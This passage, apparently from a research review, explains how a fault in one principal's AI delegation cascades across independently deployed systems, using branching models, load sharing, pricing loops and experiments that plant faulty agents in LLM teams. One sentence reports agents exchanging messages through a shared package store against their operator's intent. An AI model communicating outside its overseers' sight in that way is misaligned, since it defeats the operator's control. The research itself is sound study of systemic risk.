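# How a fault in one delegation to an AI system spreads through other systems, and what kind of failure that is

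## Delegation, accident and structural risk

Companies, public bodies and individuals now delegate tasks such as placing orders, answering customers, moving money and changing code to AI systems that act without asking first. The person or organisation that delegates a task is the *principal*. Sometimes a system does something its principal did not want and the harm stays where it began, as when a travel assistant books one traveller into the wrong hotel. But AI systems also share markets, websites and computing services, and they react to what they find there. A fault in one principal's system can therefore disrupt the systems of people who have never heard of that principal, and those systems can spread the harm further.

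Engineers have long studied how failures spread through power grids and other networks. AI systems add a complication, because each system acts on somebody's behalf, and the people they act for may have no dealings with one another.

### Delegation and its four forms

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, in which humans who want something done give responsibility for the task to one or more AI systems. They were writing about the risk of human extinction, but the definition also fits low-stakes cases, such as a firm that lets software reorder its stationery. They chose "delegation" over "assistance" because describing the system as assisting people would have meant treating it as having a perspective of its own, and they wanted to keep attention on the humans as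 the ones who act and who answer for the result.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation takes more than splitting a job into pieces and passing them out. The delegator must also assign authority and responsibility, and accountability for the outcome comes with them. They allow the delegator to be an AI system too, so an assistant may pass part of its job to a second system, which passes part of that to a third. Each step in their proposed chain rests on an agreement, and a party that suffers a loss can claim against the next one down. Two firms that each run their own AI system have not delegated anything to each other, and they usually have no such agreement about those systems.

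Critch and Krueger sort delegations by how many human stakeholders (their term for principals) and how many AI systems take part. Each label lists the humans first. The illustrative examples in the table are not theirs.

| Label | Who delegates to what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One principal, one AI system | A traveller asks an assistant to book a trip |
| Single/multi | One principal, several AI systems | A warehouse owner runs a fleet of robots |
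| Multi/single | Several principals, one AI system | The residents of a building share one heating controller |
| Multi/multi | Several principals, several AI systems | Thousands of drivers follow different navigation systems on the same roads |

A principal can be an institution as well as a person. Critch and Krueger count an institution as a single stakeholder if it is organised and united enough for an AI system to treat it as if it were one human. The important condition is that its instructions are consistent. A supermarket chain may employ thousands of people, but if its buying department has one budget and one head who makes the final decisions, the purchasing system receives one set of instructions. If the finance office tells the system to cut stock while the shop managers tell it never to run out, the system has two principals who disagree, even though the chain is legally one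 company. Critch and Krueger leave it as an open research question when an institution should count as one stakeholder. An institution can also stop meeting the condition, since partners who agreed while they were building a system may disagree about its use once it works.

The definition of a single AI system is also loose. Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, so ten programs that work together can be counted as one system or ten, and either count can be useful. The label therefore depends on how much one includes. Each driver in the table has a single/single delegation, but the road network viewed as a whole has a multi/multi one. Critch and Krueger expect powerful single/single systems to end up in multi/multi settings because other people will want to share or copy them.

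### What a delegation needs in order to work

Three human abilities are, for Critch and Krueger, integral to successful delegation.

*Comprehension* is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. For example, a family lets an assistant sort its email, but no one knows that it archives every message from an unfamiliar sender, so a letter from the hospital about an operation goes unread. The family could have changed the setting in a minute if anyone had known about it.

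*Instruction* is the ability to convey to the system what it should do. Suppose a man who wants to visit his sister in Australia asks for the cheapest flight to Sydney and receives a ticket to Sydney, Nova Scotia. He understood that the system would search by price and buy at once, but he didn't make clear which Sydney he meant.

*Control* is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when the normal ways of understanding and instructing the system are not enough. For example, a café owner sees on a Sunday that her ordering system is buying milk every ten minutes. She knows what it is doing and types "stop", but it keeps buying. Only the software supplier can switch it off, so she has no control over it until the supplier's office opens on Monday.

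Critch and Krueger distinguish controlling a machine from instructing it. They consider the objection that pulling the plug is also a way of instructing a machine, but treat it as control because it overrides every other channel of communication. They also point out that some machines, such as the internet, have no owner who could switch them off.

All of this concerns a principal and the systems they use. The café owner may regain control of her own ordering system but still have no control over the dairy's, which has meanwhile wrongly registered her orders as a surge in demand.

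### Misuse, accident and structure

A failed delegation can cause harm that nobody intended, which is usually called an accident. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) found that most discussion of AI risk at the time divided the risks into misuse and accidents, and argued for a third perspective.

*Misuse risk* is the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they do so with malice. For example, a criminal can use fake but realistic video or voice recordings for automated fraud.

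*Accident risk* is the risk of harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. A typical example is a self-driving car that crashes because its software misreads its surroundings.

*Structural risk* comes from the way a technology shapes the environment and incentives in which people make decisions, and it would barely change if one actor behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's leading example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Better data processing might let a state find submarines and missile launchers that its rival thought were safe. In a crisis, the rival would then have a reason to escalate early, even if its aims were purely defensive. This could happen without any AI system malfunctioning, and the fighting need not involve AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not claim to know how plausible the scenario is.

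The environment also shapes the technology, so an event that looks like a plain accident can have wider causes. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed someone. Commentators first blamed the vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake and that engineers had switched off the emergency braking. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when a new chief executive was considering cutting their unit. On their account, career and market pressures led to the technical failure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore treat accident and structure more as perspectives to use together than as categories into which each event must fit.

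*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) still describes the division into misuse and accidents as common, and repeats the complaint that it neglects structural risks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, keep misuse and structural risk but divide much of what lies between them into misalignment and mistakes. In *misalignment* the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, with "knowingly" taken very broadly. In a *mistake* the system causes harm without knowing that it will. For example, an AI agent running a power grid is unaware that a line needs maintenance and burns it out. Both count as accidents in the 2019 sense, since in both the system behaves in a way that nobody intended. Shah and colleagues add that their areas overlap and do not cover everything.

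### Three patterns that look alike

When many AI systems go wrong in the same week, the fault may not have spread from one to the next.

Five competing food makers, for example, might buy glass jars from the same few wholesalers. Each has delegated the buying to an AI purchasing agent, with the instruction to keep the production line supplied as cheaply as possible. The agents check stock, prices and delivery times and place orders on their own. The firms have never discussed their agents with one another. Such systems are *independently deployed*, meaning that different principals put them into use without planning together how they would interact. One week the wholesalers run out of jars, prices double and two production lines stop.

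Suppose a jam maker needed 400 cases of jars and its AI agent ordered 400 pallets. The order emptied one wholesaler, and delivery times at the others rose from three days to three weeks. A pickle firm's agent responded to the delays by buying half a year's supply, more than the firm could store or pay for. Prices jumped, and a sauce maker's agent, looking for cheaper jars, bought some that did not fit the filling machine. This is a *cascade*, in which each failing system causes others to fail. The jam maker's bad order is the *first fault*, the failure in one principal's delegation that starts the wider failure. Nobody had given the pickle firm's agent an upper limit on its orders, but that weakness did no harm in an ordinary week.

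The term "cascading failure" comes from the study of infrastructure. *Modelling Interdependencies between the Electricity and Information Infrastructures* (Laprie, Kanoun and Kaâniche, 2008) uses it for cases where a failure in one infrastructure causes parts of a second one to fail. The paper describes the European blackout of November 2006, in which the shutdown of one high-voltage line in Germany cut power to about ten million customers in France, Italy and several other countries, and as far away as Morocco.

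Now suppose the jam maker's agent is no different from the others. All five firms rent their agents from the same software company, and on Monday night the company installs an update that drops decimal commas. On Tuesday morning every agent that needs 2,5 pallets orders 25. The warehouses empty just as fast, but no agent has reacted to another. If four of the firms had closed for the day, the fifth would still have placed its bad order. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which many systems fail together because they share a flawed part. AI agents are exposed to it because many of them share their most important part, the underlying language model. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for such agents, notes that an alignment failure in a widely used model therefore reaches every agent built on it. Tomašev and colleagues list this dependence on a few models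 as a possible single point of failure.

The jars can also run out when nothing is broken. Each firm has told its agent to hold a little more stock whenever deliveries slow down, as a careful human buyer would. A public holiday delays deliveries by two days. Five agents each order a little extra, which lengthens the delays, so they order extra again. By Friday the jars are gone. Each manager then reviews his agent's orders and finds none he would have refused to sign. This is a *faultless interaction*, in which every system did what its principal asked and there is no first fault to find. Safety engineers know this pattern well. In the opening chapter of the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a method of hazard analysis, Nancy Leveson writes that accidents can come from unsafe interactions of components "none of which may have failed". *Beyond Normal Accidents* makes the same point against older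 work that looked for the causes of accidents in failures.

The three weeks look the same from the warehouse floor, and the order records may not quickly show which one happened. The jam maker's order came first, but that proves little, because its agent may start work an hour before the others. An investigator would have to find out whether each agent was responding to another firm's bad order, a fault of its own, or ordinary signals that it handled as instructed. Critch and Krueger's labels do not help, since all three versions are multi/multi. The patterns can also combine. Laprie and colleagues warn that a common-cause failure can start a cascade, as it would if the five faulty orders drove a sixth firm, with an agent from a different supplier, into panic buying.

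Cascades raise the harder questions of how a fault in one principal's delegation reaches systems that other people chose, instructed and run, and how to classify the resulting failure. It could be an accident that spread, a structural failure, or a separate category defined by the involvement of many principals and many systems. Current classifications differ. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists cascading failures among multi-agent risks, under AI system safety and failures. Shah and colleagues classify harms from multi-agent dynamics, where no single agent is at fault, as structural risks.

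If a cascade is an accident, the engineers and the firm behind the system where it began should act first, by testing that system better or limiting what it may do. If the cascade is structural or in a category of its own, one careful firm may change little, and those who can change the behavior of many firms at once need to act, such as regulators, industry bodies and the operators of shared markets.

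## How one fault spreads, in theory

A fault in one principal's system can reach another principal's system as a wrong result that the second system uses, as extra work that it has to take over, or as a change in a price or other signal that it responds to automatically. The mathematics of spread differs for each route, which helps explain why one fault stops at once while a similar one spreads through a whole network.

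### A wrong output accepted as input

In a hypothetical example, a tour operator's AI agent misreads a timetable and posts on the company's website that the island ferry runs on Sundays. AI agents working for eight other businesses, including a hotel, a taxi firm and an events guide, read the page that week. Most have no use for the Sunday time or check it with the ferry company first. But each has a 10% chance of copying the error to its own employer's website, where another eight agents will read it.

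Mathematicians call this a *branching process*. Each member of one generation produces a random number of members in the next, as in a family tree. Its course depends on the *branching ratio*, R, which is the average number of further systems that one failing system causes to fail. In the simplest version,

R = number of contacts × chance of passing the fault on at each contact.

Eight contacts and a chance of 0.10 give R = 0.8. On average, the tour operator's mistake leads to 0.8 further wrong websites, those lead to 0.64 more, then to 0.51, and the numbers shrink towards zero. The whole cascade has an average size, M, made up of the first failure plus an average of R further ones, each of which starts a cascade with the same average size. So M = 1 + R × M, which gives M = 1/(1 − R) as long as R is below 1. Here M is 5, counting the tour operator.

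| Chance of passing the error on | R | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 5 failures on average |
| 0.12 | 0.96 | 25 failures on average |
| 0.15 | 1.20 | About a 31% chance of a cascade that does not die out |

Raising the chance from 0.10 to 0.12 makes the average cascade five times as large. At 0.12, the error still has a 36% chance of going no further than the tour operator, but a few very large cascades raise the average to 25.

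Once R exceeds 1, each generation is on average larger than the last, but a cascade can still die out early by chance. Let s be the probability that a cascade never dies out. A cascade survives if at least one of the failures directly caused by the first fault starts a line that never dies out. Suppose the number of direct failures follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of events that have many opportunities to occur and a small chance at each. Then the probability that no line survives is e^(−Rs), so s = 1 − e^(−Rs). For R = 1.2, s is about 0.31 (or about 0.35 if each agent has exactly eight contacts), so most cascades die out even though R is above the threshold.

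Every real cascade eventually stops. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) applies a branching process to claims that pass among language-model agents and lists four limits on the growth: the number of agents, the amount of text they can take in, their capacity to communicate and the length of the task. The ferry error stops spreading, at the latest, when every website on the island has it.

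*A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) studies code changes that AI agents propose for the same software project. It splits the chance of passing a fault on into three parts: the chance that a second change is exposed to the faulty one, the chance that it then incorporates the fault, and the chance that the checks then miss it. In the ferry example, perhaps half the agents need the Sunday time, 40% of those copy it without asking the ferry company, and half of the copies get past the employer's review. The chance of passing the fault on is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.10.

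Incorporation makes this kind of spread hard to undo. In Russo's hypothetical case, one change to a billing program wrongly leaves the last day out of each billing period. An agent making a second change sees a test fail and makes it pass by leaving out the last day as well. Undoing the first change no longer repairs the program, which still counts 30 days in March. Similarly, the tour operator can correct its page on Monday, but the taxi firm's page will still be wrong. If the taxi firm had only displayed the operator's page on its own site, one correction would have fixed both.

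An error also does more damage the longer it stays in place. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models a group of linked agents working in rounds. In each round, an agent that holds an error has a chance β of passing it to each agent that reads its output, and a chance δ of dropping it. If every agent has the same number of readers, the number of agents holding the error grows at first when β × readers is greater than δ. With eight readers, β = 0.02 and δ = 0.2, the ratio of β × readers to δ is 0.8, the same R as before. If the agents take twice as long to correct themselves, δ falls to 0.1 and the ratio rises to 1.6, so the error spreads.

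### When the number of contacts misleads

Giving every system eight contacts is a simplification. A fault that moves along links tends to arrive at systems with many links, for the same reason that your friends have, on average, more friends than you do. Russo therefore counts the onward links a fault can take after it has crossed one. This number, κ, is the average squared number of links minus the average number of links, all divided by the average number of links. R is κ times the chance of crossing a link.

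Russo compares two sets of ten code changes, in which two changes are linked if they are open at the same time and modify the same file. In the first set, the links form a ring, so each change has two links, and a fault that arrives along one can spread onward only along the other. In the second, one large change is linked to each of nine small ones, which are not linked to one another. The average number of links per change falls from 2 in the first set to 1.8 in the second, but κ rises from 1 to 4, because a fault that reaches the large change can spread along eight more links. In a large random network with the second set's mix of links, faults would keep spreading if they crossed more than a quarter of the links they reached, while a network in which every change had two links could never sustain a spread.

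Across 33,105 changes that AI agents had proposed in 2,731 public software projects, Russo found an average of 2.6 links per change, but a change reached by crossing a link had about 108 onward links on average. Thirteen projects held 42.5% of the changes, and under the model, a fault that crossed one link in twenty would keep spreading on its own in each of them.

These figures measure opportunities for a fault to spread, and they probably overstate how many existed at any one time, because Russo counted links over seven months and no project had more than 139 changes open at once. The links are also between changes within shared projects, where participants can agree on rules for review. Only 698 of the 42,600 links joined changes from different makers' coding products, so the data provide little evidence about contact between independently deployed systems.

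The effect of more contacts on R depends on whether they share a fixed amount of communication. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) compare two cases in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*. If each new reader sees as much of an agent's output as the existing readers do, R rises with the number of readers. If the agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its readers, each link weakens as readers are added, and R stays the same. A public web page is closer to the first case, and an agent limited to twenty messages a day is closer to the second.

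Cutting links also makes mistakes harder to catch, because agents can use one another's answers to check their own. Niu and colleagues work through an illustrative network of 32 agents, each of which receives independent opinions that are right 65% of the time and follows the majority. An agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. Given the exposure they assume for each link, errors multiply in such a network if an agent that meets an error adopts it more than 52% of the time. Above that rate, no network in this example can both reach that accuracy and keep errors from spreading. They acknowledge that the assumption of independent opinions is generous, since AI agents may share errors from their training. Sixteen agents built on one model could all make the same mistake, and an agent that followed the majority would then adopt it.

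### Work that moves to the survivors

Overload can bring down systems that never receive a wrong result. In another hypothetical example, ten servers, each running at 85% of capacity, handle requests from the AI agents of several hundred firms. One firm's bookkeeping agent mistakenly packs ten years of invoices into a single file, and the server that receives it runs out of memory and crashes. The other nine take over its work and run at 94%, and so far no other firm has lost anything.

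The bookkeeping agent receives no answer, so it sends the file again and a second server crashes. The remaining eight would now have to run at 106% of capacity. When one of them fails, the other seven would need to run at 121%, and soon all ten are down. The agent sent the file only twice, so eight of the servers failed without receiving it.

The model divides the total work, which equals the full capacity of 8.5 servers, equally among the remaining servers. They can handle it as long as at least 8.5 servers' worth of capacity is left, so the group can lose one server but not two. At 75% load it could lose two, and at 60% it could lose four. The model assumes that the servers are identical, that work moves immediately, that every server above 100% load fails and that no one turns requests away. Operators can stop the failures from spreading by refusing some requests. Customers' agents can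 make matters worse by repeating unanswered requests. With nine servers left, a rise of about 6% in requests would use up all the spare capacity.

A fixed branching ratio describes this badly, because every failure adds to the load on all the survivors. Someone who studied only the first crash would count no further failures and might conclude that R was zero. The system was dangerous because it lacked slack, which is part of what the sociologist Charles Perrow meant by tight coupling.

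The servers failed in a cascade, but for the several hundred firms this was a common-cause failure, since they all lost a service they shared. An investigator who looked only at the firms would miss the cascade. In *Looking Forward*, a chapter on the reliability of AI agents, Xing and Lin (2025) expect failures to move more often in this direction, from hardware and system software up to the agents that depend on them, than from the agents down.

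### Two booksellers and a loop

Automatic responses can also trigger each other when no system has crashed or returned a wrong result. In the spring of 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91. The next day both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million.

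The biologist began to record the prices, and *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* explains how they rose. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each daily round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268, and they doubled about every three days. At that rate a price of $135 takes about 51 rounds to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93, recorded on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 1.27 times as much.

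In the general model, two programs each multiply the other's latest price by a fixed number, with no upper or lower limit on prices. If the product of the two numbers is above 1, prices rise without end, and if it is below 1, they fall. Two sellers who both used 0.9983 would have cut their prices by about a third of one percent per round, eventually below what they had paid for the book.

Neither rule was strange on its own. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes a *Financial Times* report that sellers could use software to keep their prices, say, $1 below their rivals'. Eisen supposes that profnath had a copy and wanted to offer the lowest price by a small margin. He thinks bordeebook probably had no copy, counted on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and charged more so that it could buy the book elsewhere if someone ordered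 it. If a competitor had always charged $100, profnath would have charged $99.83 and bordeebook $127.06, both sensible prices.

The case is therefore closer to a faultless interaction than to a cascade from a first fault. Both programs read prices correctly and followed their rules, and the spiral needed both of them. Both sellers left out a price limit, which one could call a fault, and Eisen remarks that neither program had a sanity check. But neither omission did harm until the other seller's rule came into play, so the trouble did not begin in any single delegation. The conclusion that the interaction was faultless rests partly on Eisen's guesses about what the sellers wanted.

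Even the most thorough check of profnath's program alone would not have revealed the spiral. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) therefore calls for assessing such effects at the level of the whole system.

A loop can also spread a genuine first fault. Suppose a seller's program misplaces a decimal point and other programs react to the wrong price. The disturbance fades if each reaction is smaller than the change that prompted it, and grows if each is larger. In the flash crash of May 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales on the American stock market, with much larger sums at stake.

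### Systems that react only to several failures

In the ferry example, a single wrong page could mislead an agent. A more cautious agent might compare several pages and change its own page only when enough of the others had changed. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) studies networks whose members follow such a rule. Watts had fashions, collective action and power failures in mind, but his model fits any system with two states, such as working and failed.

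Each member of the network fails once the fraction of its neighbours that have failed reaches a set threshold, and it never recovers. The links are random and few compared with the size of the network, and the process starts with one failed member or a very small group. With a threshold of 18%, a single failed neighbour is enough to make a member with five neighbours fail, because one in five is 20%, but not a member with six, because one in six is under 17%.

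Watts calls a member *vulnerable* if one failed neighbour is enough to bring it down. He calls a cascade *global* if it reaches a sizeable share of even a very large network. His central result is that a single failure can set off a global cascade only if the vulnerable members form a connected group that also makes up a sizeable share of the network. The failure spreads through this group first, which leaves many of the sturdier members with several failed neighbours, and they fail too. The condition resembles the one for the branching process, in that a failure moving along the links must lead, on average, to more than one further vulnerable member.

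Links therefore help failures spread but also make members less vulnerable to them. In a network with fewer than about one neighbour per member, there are too few links for failures to spread far. With many neighbours per member, hardly any members are vulnerable, because one failure is a small share of each member's neighbours. At a threshold of 0.18, global cascades happen when members have between about one and about six neighbours on average.

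Large failures are harder to foresee at the upper end of that range. Watts ran 1,000 trials just inside it. Almost all the failures died out quickly, but one spread through essentially the entire network, and nothing about its starting point set it apart beforehand. A long record of small, contained failures is therefore weak evidence that a network of this type is safe. Near the lower end, cascades come in all sizes, and the members with the most links are far more likely than others to set off a large one, but at the upper end they are hardly more likely to do so.

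In Watts's model, cascades become possible in more networks when thresholds differ from member to member, because some members are both easily tipped and well connected. When the number of links differs instead, the network becomes more resistant to random failures. This second result seems to contradict Russo's model, in which uneven links make spread easier. The models differ because Russo's treats each faulty neighbour as a separate chance of infection, so extra links always add danger, whereas in Watts's each neighbour counts for less when there are more of them. Whether a well-connected AI agent spreads faults or stops them therefore depends on how it combines its inputs, which a map of its connections does not show.

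### Small losses, large losses

The size of the initial fault matters as well. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) models banks that lend to one another. Every bank owes the same total to other banks and is owed that same total by them. Each also has outside creditors, such as depositors and employees, whom it must pay first. If one bank suffers a loss and cannot repay the other banks in full, they may fail in turn. The main results assume that a bank in trouble recovers nothing by selling its investments early, and that the debts between banks are large.

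Which network of banks is safest depends on whether the loss exceeds the system's spare money, meaning what all the banks together would have left after paying their outside creditors if no loss had occurred. If the loss is smaller, the safest arrangement is for every bank to borrow equally from every other, because many lenders then share the damage. The most fragile is a ring, where each bank borrows from only one other bank. If the loss is larger, the fully connected network becomes as fragile as the ring, and every bank in it fails. Networks made of groups with very weak ties to each other are then less fragile.

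The reversal appears in a small illustrative case where ten banks each have $1 million to spare and owe $20 million to the other banks. The turning point is therefore a loss of $10 million. The table shows how many banks fail, including the one that suffers the loss.

| Who lends to whom | Loss of $5.5 million | Loss of $12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank to every other | 1 bank fails | 10 banks fail |
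| Each bank to the next in a ring | 5 banks fail | 10 banks fail |
| Two separate groups of five | 5 banks fail | 5 banks fail |

After the smaller loss, the stricken bank is $4.5 million short on its debts to other banks. Nine lenders can absorb half a million each, but four lenders in a separate group would lose more than a million each and fail. After the larger loss, even nine lenders cannot absorb the shortfall. The separate group limits the failures to five banks because the stricken bank's outside creditors, such as depositors or employees, bear the part of the loss that the group cannot absorb. Counting only bank failures therefore makes the separation look better than it is.

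The ten servers follow a similar pattern, in which sharing load protects all of them up to a limit and exposes all of them beyond it. Together they survived one crash and collapsed after two. If the operator had run them as two separate groups of five, one crash would have pushed the other four servers in its group to 106% and brought them down, but the second group would have kept working.

It is uncertain how far the result applies to AI systems, because it depends on how debt works. Banks repay less than they owe when they do badly, but no more than they owe when they do well. Acemoglu and his co-authors point out that if a network passes on gains and losses equally, the ring is as stable as any other regular arrangement. Two firms' AI agents usually owe each other nothing. The analogy is strongest when the agents share a reserve, such as computing capacity or a wholesaler's stock, and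 weakest when they only read each other's output.

### What theory cannot settle

Predicting a cascade with the branching process requires knowing the contacts between systems and the chance that a fault crosses each one. Russo measured contacts within software projects, but not the chance that a fault crosses them. In a pilot study, he tried to replay 20 pairs of real code changes with a planted fault. He could reconstruct 17 pairs, but none met the conditions for a measurement, because a recorded change cannot react to a new fault. Researchers have measured how errors spread among AI agents in the laboratory, but in groups they assembled themselves. Niu and colleagues state that their test does not estimate spontaneous spread. R appears to be unmeasured for independently deployed AI systems.

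When R is near the threshold, even a good measurement might not show which side it is on. If someone recorded 1,000 separate contacts and the fault crossed 12% of them, the true chance of crossing could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 14%. With eight contacts per system, R could then be anywhere from 0.8, where cascades are short, to 1.12, where some do not die out.

A sudden rise in failures would not prove that R had passed 1 either. Russo describes another possible cause in software projects: AI agents submit more changes than people can review, and tired reviewers let more faults through. Failures then rise sharply even if no fault spreads from one change to another. Comparing projects with similar review capacity but different patterns of shared files could help distinguish the two explanations, but a principal who sees only its own system cannot make that comparison. Xing and Lin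 list mapping the dependencies between the layers of an AI system as an open research problem. When systems belong to different principals, there may be nobody responsible for mapping the dependencies between them.

The models also hold fixed some things that change in real systems. In Watts's model, members keep their thresholds, and the booksellers' programs kept their multipliers until somebody noticed. Russo notes that an AI agent can respond differently to the same contact after a new message or a failed test, without any retraining. An agent can also create a connection that nobody had mapped. In July 2026, agents that their operator had meant to keep separate exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages. Adaptation can also lower R, for example when an agent starts checking a source that has misled it before. Either way, an estimate from ordinary weeks may no longer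 hold in the week of the fault.

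## Experiments that put a fault into a group of AI agents

Whether a fault spreads depends on what an agent does with a wrong message from another agent. It may copy the error, correct it or never read it. Researchers can observe this in experiments, where they know the right answer and can often choose which agent will get it wrong. Most researchers have tested teams that one operator set up for a single job. Work on agents that act for different people is newer.

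The number of operators matters because it determines who can repair a fault. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents and can change any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment and agree on its rules, but none can change another's agents. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure that has no central authority. Results from teams carry over only partly to independently deployed systems, because a team's designer can have one agent review another's work, whereas the jam maker in the earlier example has no say in how the pickle firm's agent checks anything.

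### One faulty member of a team

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent in a team unreliable without warning the others and measured how much worse the team performed. They used six existing team designs with two to five agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. The teams wrote short programs, solved arithmetic puzzles with hidden traps, translated ambiguous sentences and judged which of two chatbot answers was better. In some runs the researchers rewrote one agent's instructions to make it produce hard-to-spot mistakes. In others they intercepted one agent's messages and altered a fifth of the lines or sentences.

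The damage depended on the team's shape. In linear teams, where each agent hands its work to the next, performance fell by 23.7% on average. It fell by 10.5% in flat teams, where all agents exchange messages, and by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, where one agent sits above others that also communicate among themselves. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent at the top, which receives several versions of the same answer and can reject a bad one. But they tested only two teams of each shape, and the faulty agent's job varied. In the linear teams it was the coder, while in one of the hierarchical teams it was one of two agents debating the same question. Some of the protection may therefore come from having a second agent do the same work rather than from the team's shape.

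*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) draws a similar distinction between copying work and dividing it. Agents that answer the same question can outvote a bad answer, but when each agent does a different part of a job, the job fails if any part fails. If ten agents each do their part correctly 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 60% of the time, even though no error has spread between agents.

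Faulty agents cut performance by 22.6% in programming but by only 4.7% in translation, where a slightly wrong phrase does less harm. Errors that looked like working code did more damage than broken syntax. In all six teams, a code comment claiming the bug was fixed could lead other agents to accept the wrong line. Faults also did more harm in agents that gave instructions than in those that followed them. One team solved 26.8% of the programming problems with a faulty engineer and 22.0% with a faulty product manager.

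Some planted errors improved the results, by as much as 12.1% for a debating team that judged texts. In one programming run, another agent spotted the planted mistake and asked for a correction, and the first agent fixed an older bug at the same time. In debates between copies of one model, a strange error could also break up a repetitive exchange. When the researchers raised the share of wrong lines in a message from 40% to 60%, three of the six teams did better because the other agents asked for corrections. A larger fault is therefore not always more dangerous. For example, a supplier's agent might accept a mistaken order for 400 pallets of jars but query one for 400 million.

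The models could often recognise errors when something prompted them to look. After Huang and colleagues told the agents to challenge one another and added an inspector, one linear team regained 96.4% of its lost performance. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are much less capable than the models of 2026, so the exact losses may be different now.

These results show how much a fault harms a team, but not which agents adopted the error. Xie and colleagues, whose model of agents working in rounds appeared in the previous section, tracked this in an experiment. They planted a recognisable error in the instructions of the agent that starts the work, then counted the agents that had adopted it after each message. In teams arranged as a chain, the count rose in steps as the error passed from one agent to the next. An unusual error is easier to trace because, if the third agent repeats it, it almost certainly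 came from the first, whereas a common mistake could be the third agent's own.

### Errors that arise in ordinary work

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four arrangements of several agents, without planting any errors. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main comparison used up to four agents, and a smaller test used up to nine. The tasks included searching the web, analysing company finances, crafting objects in Minecraft and repairing software. Every arrangement had the same instructions, tools and computing budget.

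| Arrangement | How the agents communicate | Tasks completed | Error amplification in the work logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No other agents | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Not at all; a program joins their answers | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | Each with every other | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralized | Each with a coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | With a coordinator and partly with one another | 45.2% | 5.1 |

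The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, drawn from the logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It does not mean that one error turned into 17, and it is not a branching ratio. Because the independent agents exchanged no messages, an error could reach the final answer but not another agent, so this is not a cascade in the sense used here.

The effect on finished tasks was much smaller. Kim, Gu and colleagues say that teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The averages in the table imply a ratio of 1.18 for independent teams and close to 1 for the others. After the researchers accounted for other features, such as efficiency, the amplification figure was not a statistically significant predictor of which teams succeeded (p = 0.658). It seemed to matter more on tasks that a single agent already did well, but that result was not statistically significant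 after they corrected for the number of effects they tested.

Wasted effort explains part of what looks like multiplying error. In the Minecraft tasks, every team arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns. A team with a coordinator split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, and used up its budget on messages. In financial analysis, where agents could study company filings and news separately, the same arrangement did 81% better than a single agent.

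Error rates by type are more informative about how errors spread. Agents with a coordinator left out needed information at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Where agents or a coordinator checked the work, factual errors fell by an average of 22.7%. But hybrid teams also passed rounding errors along the same links that carried corrections, which raised their rate of numerical mistakes to 26.4%, above the 20.9% to 24.1% of single agents. Their rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages, was 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for teams with only a coordinator. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* summarises other studies of team layout, which find that moderately sparse communication works best because it holds back errors while still letting useful information through.

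Many team failures also begin between agents. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues derived a classification of failures from 150 expert-annotated records of team runs. According to *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, misalignment between agents and missing verification dominate. "Misalignment" here means that the agents work at cross-purposes, not that one of them knowingly does harm. Such a failure may start without a faulty agent, like the faultless interactions described earlier. But the share of failures that arise between agents does not measure how many further agents each failure brings down, so it cannot stand in for R.

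### Agents with different principals

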